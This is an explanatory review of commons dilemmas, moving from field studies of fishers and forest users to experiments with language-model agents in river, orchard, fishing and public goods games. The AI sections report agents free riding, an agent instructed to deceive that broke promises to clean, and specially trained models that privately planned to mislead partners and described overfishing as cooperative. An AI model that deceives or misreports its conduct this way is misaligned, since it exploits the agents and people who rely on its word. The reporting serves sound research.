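Field studies suggest that more cooperative people exploit shared resources less. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied fishers who earned most or all of their income from open-access waters. They measured the fishers' cooperativeness and patience in experiments and compared the results with how they fished. Both the more cooperative and the more patient fishers exploited the fishing grounds less. The link with patience makes sense if defecting brings gains early and larger losses later, as it does on the lake they fished.

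Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017), in *A glance into the willingness to reduce overfishing*, estimated how much a fisher gains by defecting. At a lake in north-eastern Brazil, about two thirds of fishers used nets with a mesh under five centimetres, which catch many young fish. Nine fishers who often used both kinds of net reported catching 16% more per hour with the small mesh. Small fish sell for about half the usual price, so this suggests an income about 8% higher. The estimate compares the same people using different nets, so it is a switching gain, and it leaves out the nets' effect on future catches.

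The researchers then invited 69 owners of small-mesh nets to bid for ten new nets with a larger mesh. Bidders could ask for up to 50 reais (about five days' income), ask for nothing, or offer to pay, and the winners would hand over their old nets.

| Bid | Fishers |
|---|---|
| Refused to exchange | 12 |
| Asked for money | 7 |
| Would exchange for nothing | 41 |
| Offered to pay | 9 |

Most fishers were therefore willing to swap without compensation. Those who thought overfishing could be stopped bid more, which fits conditional cooperation. Some may have swapped just to replace a used net with a new one, which cost 50 reais in the shops, but the age of the old net did not predict the bids. The 12 who refused turned down a deal that could have given them a new net and enough money to buy a second, perhaps because people tend to overvalue what they already own.

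Other evidence from fishers is less encouraging. In *From the lab to the field*, Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2010) report an experiment at a private fishing facility where groups of recreational fishers earned more if they caught fewer fish. The fishers did not cooperate when that meant fishing less. People who fish for pleasure may lose enjoyment by fishing less, so their behaviour may not be a good guide to how people who fish for a living would act.

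Rules can also have unintended effects. The Innovation Lab for Assets and Market Access (2017) reports a game in which Tanzanian fishers were paid for the beans they harvested from a shared stock that behaved like a fish population. The threat of punishment for using illegal gear cut its use from 5.6% of the time to 2.8%, but the fishers also harvested faster and were 50% more likely to exhaust the stock. Sanctions in laboratory public goods games target low contributions directly, whereas this one targeted only one way of overfishing.

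*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, 2010) combined experiments, surveys and forest measurements for 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better, partly because conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol to keep others from breaking the rules. These results support Ostrom's view that users can enforce rules themselves, but they also suggest that some groups have more members willing to do it.

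*The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* examines whether formal rules can make up for a lack of people with cooperative values. Groups had the best forests only when they had both cooperative values and rules on forest use. The result held after accounting for earlier differences between the groups and for people not having joined them at random.

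## What happens when the players are AI agents?

When AI agents play social dilemmas together, free riders usually earn more than the cooperators in their group, as they do among people. A single cooperator can sometimes keep a public good going for the whole group, but it can't protect a resource that the others can use up. The agents in these experiments are language models, which read a description of the game and reply with a move. Experimenters can therefore set the mix of cooperators and free riders directly, by choosing which model plays each position, what goals its instructions include, or what text it learns from beforehand.

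### One cooperative model among four others

Guo and colleagues got their Schelling curves from agents told to care either about the group or only about themselves. In their main experiments, they assigned no such roles and told every agent that only the apples it ate itself would count. In the river game, an agent can clean only after picking up two tools in the right order, which it must discover by trial and error. In the orchard game, an eaten apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 moves on the same map and kept notes from one trial to the next.

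Some groups consisted of five copies of one model. The mixed groups contained one copy each of Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol. Each group played each game on three randomly generated maps. Claude earned the most of any model when it played with its own copies, but not in the mixed groups.

| | Five copies of Claude | Claude with four other models |
|---|---|---|
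| River: Claude's earnings | Highest of any model | Far lower |
| River: group's earnings | Highest of any group | Second highest |
| Orchard: Claude's earnings | 13.5 points a trial | About the same as the other models |
| Orchard: how long the apples lasted | Longest of any group | No longer than with five copies of another model |

In the mixed river game, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude kept cleaning even though it had recorded in its notes that one companion never cleaned. The models that cleaned least had the largest gains in earnings compared with playing among copies of themselves.

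Guo and colleagues conclude that Claude gave up earnings to keep the river clean. But the drop in its earnings comes from comparing two different groups, so it doesn't show that Claude would have earned more by stopping. Because its companions cleaned so little, cleaning may have been the choice that earned Claude the most, as it was for a lone cooperator in the runs with assigned roles.

In the orchard, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, though it still waited for them to reach their most valuable stage. After the second trial of one game, it wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others". Agents could also fire a beam that sent another agent back to its starting area and froze it for 12 moves. Claude tried this on the agent that was stripping the most trees, but it didn't work. The other four models had earned between 8.6 and 10.2 points a trial when playing with copies of themselves,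 and some earned slightly more in the mixed group.

Free riders can enjoy a clean river but can't undo the cleaning, whereas in the orchard they can eat whatever a restrained agent leaves, just as the other users of the three-user lake took what a restrained user left.

Free riding also appeared among identical agents. In one trial with five copies of GPT-6-Luna, one copy ate 39 apples without going near the river, while another cleaned 49 patches and ate none. For nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. Agents saw only their own scores, so one that had harvested while others cleaned could easily credit its success to harvesting. This resembles the trial-and-error learning that Burton-Chellew and West think explains falling contributions among people. Even five copies of Claude kept their orchard alive for less time after the second trial, because almost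 every copy came to expect the others to eat whatever it saved.

### One deceptive agent among three cooperators

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) uses instructions to create a mixed population. Four copies of Google's Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds, and in each round an agent could clean or harvest. Eight units of waste accumulated per round and each cleaner removed four, so two cleaners were enough. The harvesters split the available apples equally, and cleaners got nothing.

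Cooperative agents were told to care about the others' payoffs as much as their own. Deceptive agents were told to care more about their own payoff and to consider misleading the others. Neutral agents received neither instruction. In some games, each agent could send the group a one-sentence message every round. The table gives average earnings per round.

| Group | With messages: the lone agent | With messages: each of the other three | No messages: the lone agent | No messages: each of the other three |
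|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three cooperative | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| One cooperative, three deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| One neutral, three cooperative | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |

A deceptive agent playing with three cooperative agents earned 1.62 more per round than each of them when the agents could not exchange messages, and 5.75 more when they could. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, it had promised to clean. The cooperative agents each cleaned in 62–63% of rounds without messages and in 71–78% with them. This raised the average number of cleaners among the three from just under 1.9 to between 2.1 and 2.3, enough to keep the river clean. The group's total earnings therefore rose from 10.18 to 11.27, but the deceptive agent earned 3.37 more and each of the others 0.76 less.

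Deceptive agents did best when rare. One alone among cooperators earned 7.13, while those in a group with three of them earned 3.32 each. When agents could send messages, the group with three deceptive agents earned 10.75 in total, while the group with three cooperative agents and a neutral one earned 8.67, because the cooperative agents cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. More cooperation doesn't always help in this game, as in Schelling's example, where the group earned the most when an eighth of its members defected.

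Agents gained much less from deception in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a partner they cheated can stop cooperating. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each pairing of roles played 15 games with messages and 15 without. A cooperative agent earned 1.68 a round against a deceptive partner, who earned 1.63. Tirapongprasert and colleagues then used the replicator equation to calculate which type would spread. With messages, the deceptive type died out. Without messages, it could take over in about a quarter of the calculations, which they repeated on resampled game results to account for uncertainty in the payoffs.

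### Replacing one fisher in five

Training can also make some agents cooperators and others defectors. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. One copy's training texts described most users as wanting to help others, while another's described most users as wanting to exploit others. The researchers call the resulting models prosocial and antisocial.

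The models then played a fishing simulation in groups of five, each instructed to maximise its own long-term income. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock returns to 100 tons every month. The game lasts up to 12 months, and the agents talk after each catch.

| Group | Groups that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average total catch per agent |
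|---|---|---|---|
| Five original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 112.6 tons |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 108.6 tons |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 81.7 tons |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 33.8 tons |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20.2 tons |

A single antisocial agent took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while its companions took 10 each. In all 15 runs, it privately planned during that month to mislead the others. Afterwards, in 32 of 39 cases, it asked for more than it had promised to take.

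In one run, the antisocial agent caught 25 tons in the first month and 24 in the second, which emptied the lake. Its total of 49 tons was about twice that of three of its companions, who caught 24 tons each, and the fourth caught only 14. But an original agent in a group without an antisocial member caught more than 112 tons over the year. The inequality that Kumar and colleagues report implies averages of roughly 60 tons for the antisocial agent and 27 for each companion, if the four companions caught equal amounts. The antisocial agent caught the most in its group, but only about half of what it could have caught by holding back.

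Five agents running the prosocial model exhausted the lake in most runs, while five running the original model never did. Text describing people as helpful evidently didn't teach the model how much to fish.

The results also depend on the model. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, groups of five original agents collapsed about half the time, so an antisocial agent had less cooperation to destroy. Training on text about bad behaviour by AI also had a different effect from training on text about bad behaviour by people. A copy of Qwen trained on text about misaligned AI usually overfished in the first month, but its private reasoning almost always described its catch as cooperative, and 5 of the 15 groups it joined lasted the year.

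### Reasoning and instructions

Early results suggested that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, free ride more than other language models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2006 experiment in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds with the original payoffs. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round and would earn 52 if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody did. The table counts agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer as free riders.

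| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last four rows are reasoning models. The output of one included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round. Groups of o1-mini ended up earning about as much as if nobody had ever contributed. But o3-mini never free rode at medium reasoning, and the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from one run each. The models that cooperated enforced cooperation differently from people. Llama gave about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, while people in the original experiment punished more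 often than they rewarded.

In one-off games, newer models usually defect whether or not they reason. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four such games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds, and a game in which whoever names the lower price earns more. Every possible combination of models played three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in most of the games.

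GPT-4o also earned the least. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate, it averaged –0.13, while the other five averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. The others gained from meeting a cooperator, and GPT-4o would have earned more if every player had defected.

Instructions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was doing what it was asked. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal, so any selfish goal came from the model itself. Their 2025 experiment is therefore better evidence of how models behave by default, though the models it tested are now old.

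### Mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues also tested four changes to the games that could make cooperation worthwhile. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, or meet new partners and see how those partners had behaved before. They could also use a mediator or a contract, which would work as follows in the five-player game.

A mediator makes choices for anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows beforehand. Suppose the rule is to contribute for all five players if all five delegate, and otherwise to contribute nothing. If the other four players delegate, Ann earns 30 by delegating too and only 10 by keeping her money.

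Under a contract, players pay one another depending on what they do. If Ann's group agrees that anyone who keeps their money must pay the others 5 in total, the payment exceeds the switching gain of 4, so Ann earns 1 less by keeping her money than by contributing.

In theory, each of these changes can sustain full cooperation among purely selfish players, provided that repeated games are likely to continue and records of past behaviour are detailed enough. In practice, their results differed a lot. The second column below shows average earnings when all the models were equally common, and the third shows earnings after successful models had become more common under the replicator equation, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

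| Change to the game | Equal mixture of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Records that include partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Records of the partner's own behaviour | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the game is unchanged, successful models spread and the little cooperation there is disappears. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, successful models replace those that handle the new rules badly, and nearly all players end up cooperating.

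Records of past behaviour worked worst. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so a good reputation did little to help an agent. More than half of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended. The records worked even less well when they included information about a partner's earlier partners, perhaps because the models struggled with the longer histories.

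### Scarcity

How quickly a resource renews can matter more than which company's model is using it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model shared an energy reserve. Each was told to keep its own electricity running, and the copies could not communicate. The study tested a GPT, a Gemini and a Grok model. All three kept the reserve healthy when demand was at or below its maximum refill rate, and all three drained it when demand was 10% or 20% higher.

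At the higher level of demand, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the reserve's maximum refill rate. The agents could have avoided this by cutting their demand early. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The models behaved as if they gave later rounds little weight, which suggests poor planning as much as selfishness. Because the groups were uniform, the experiment doesn't show whether a patient agent would have earned less than impatient ones.

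### Roles and preferences

The same model can cooperate in one case and defect in another, unlike a strain of yeast, which is either a producer or a nonproducer. Claude left apples to regrow among its own copies but stopped doing so among other models, without any change in its instructions. Five copies of GPT-6-Luna divided themselves into cleaners and free riders. Gemma became deceptive because of two sentences in its instructions, and would presumably have stopped if the researchers had removed them. Kumar and colleagues' training is harder to undo than an instruction, but its effect also depended on the setting. The antisocial model sent almost no money to a person with a record of exploiting others, but most of its money to a random device with the same record.

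These experiments also measure payoffs in apples, fish or points that the researchers tell the models to collect, which may not match a model's own preferences, if it has any. Kumar and colleagues tested preferences separately by offering models two tasks and making them do the one they picked. The original model chose tasks that would help the user far more readily than tasks described as serving its own interest. The antisocial model had the same preference, but it was much weaker. On Binmore's view, the numbers in a game should already reflect everything that affects a player's choices. If a model's choices change with the wording of its instructions, we can't tell from the points alone which game it is playing.

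Models may also recognise a famous game instead of reasoning about it. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect that its simplicity or its frequent appearance in training text helped. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by not telling agents how their actions affect their payoffs. Agents harvest from a shared stock, see how some of the others fared, can give up some of their own payoff to punish one of them, and vote on a rule for the group. They have to work out the consequences of overharvesting, as people sharing a real fishery do.
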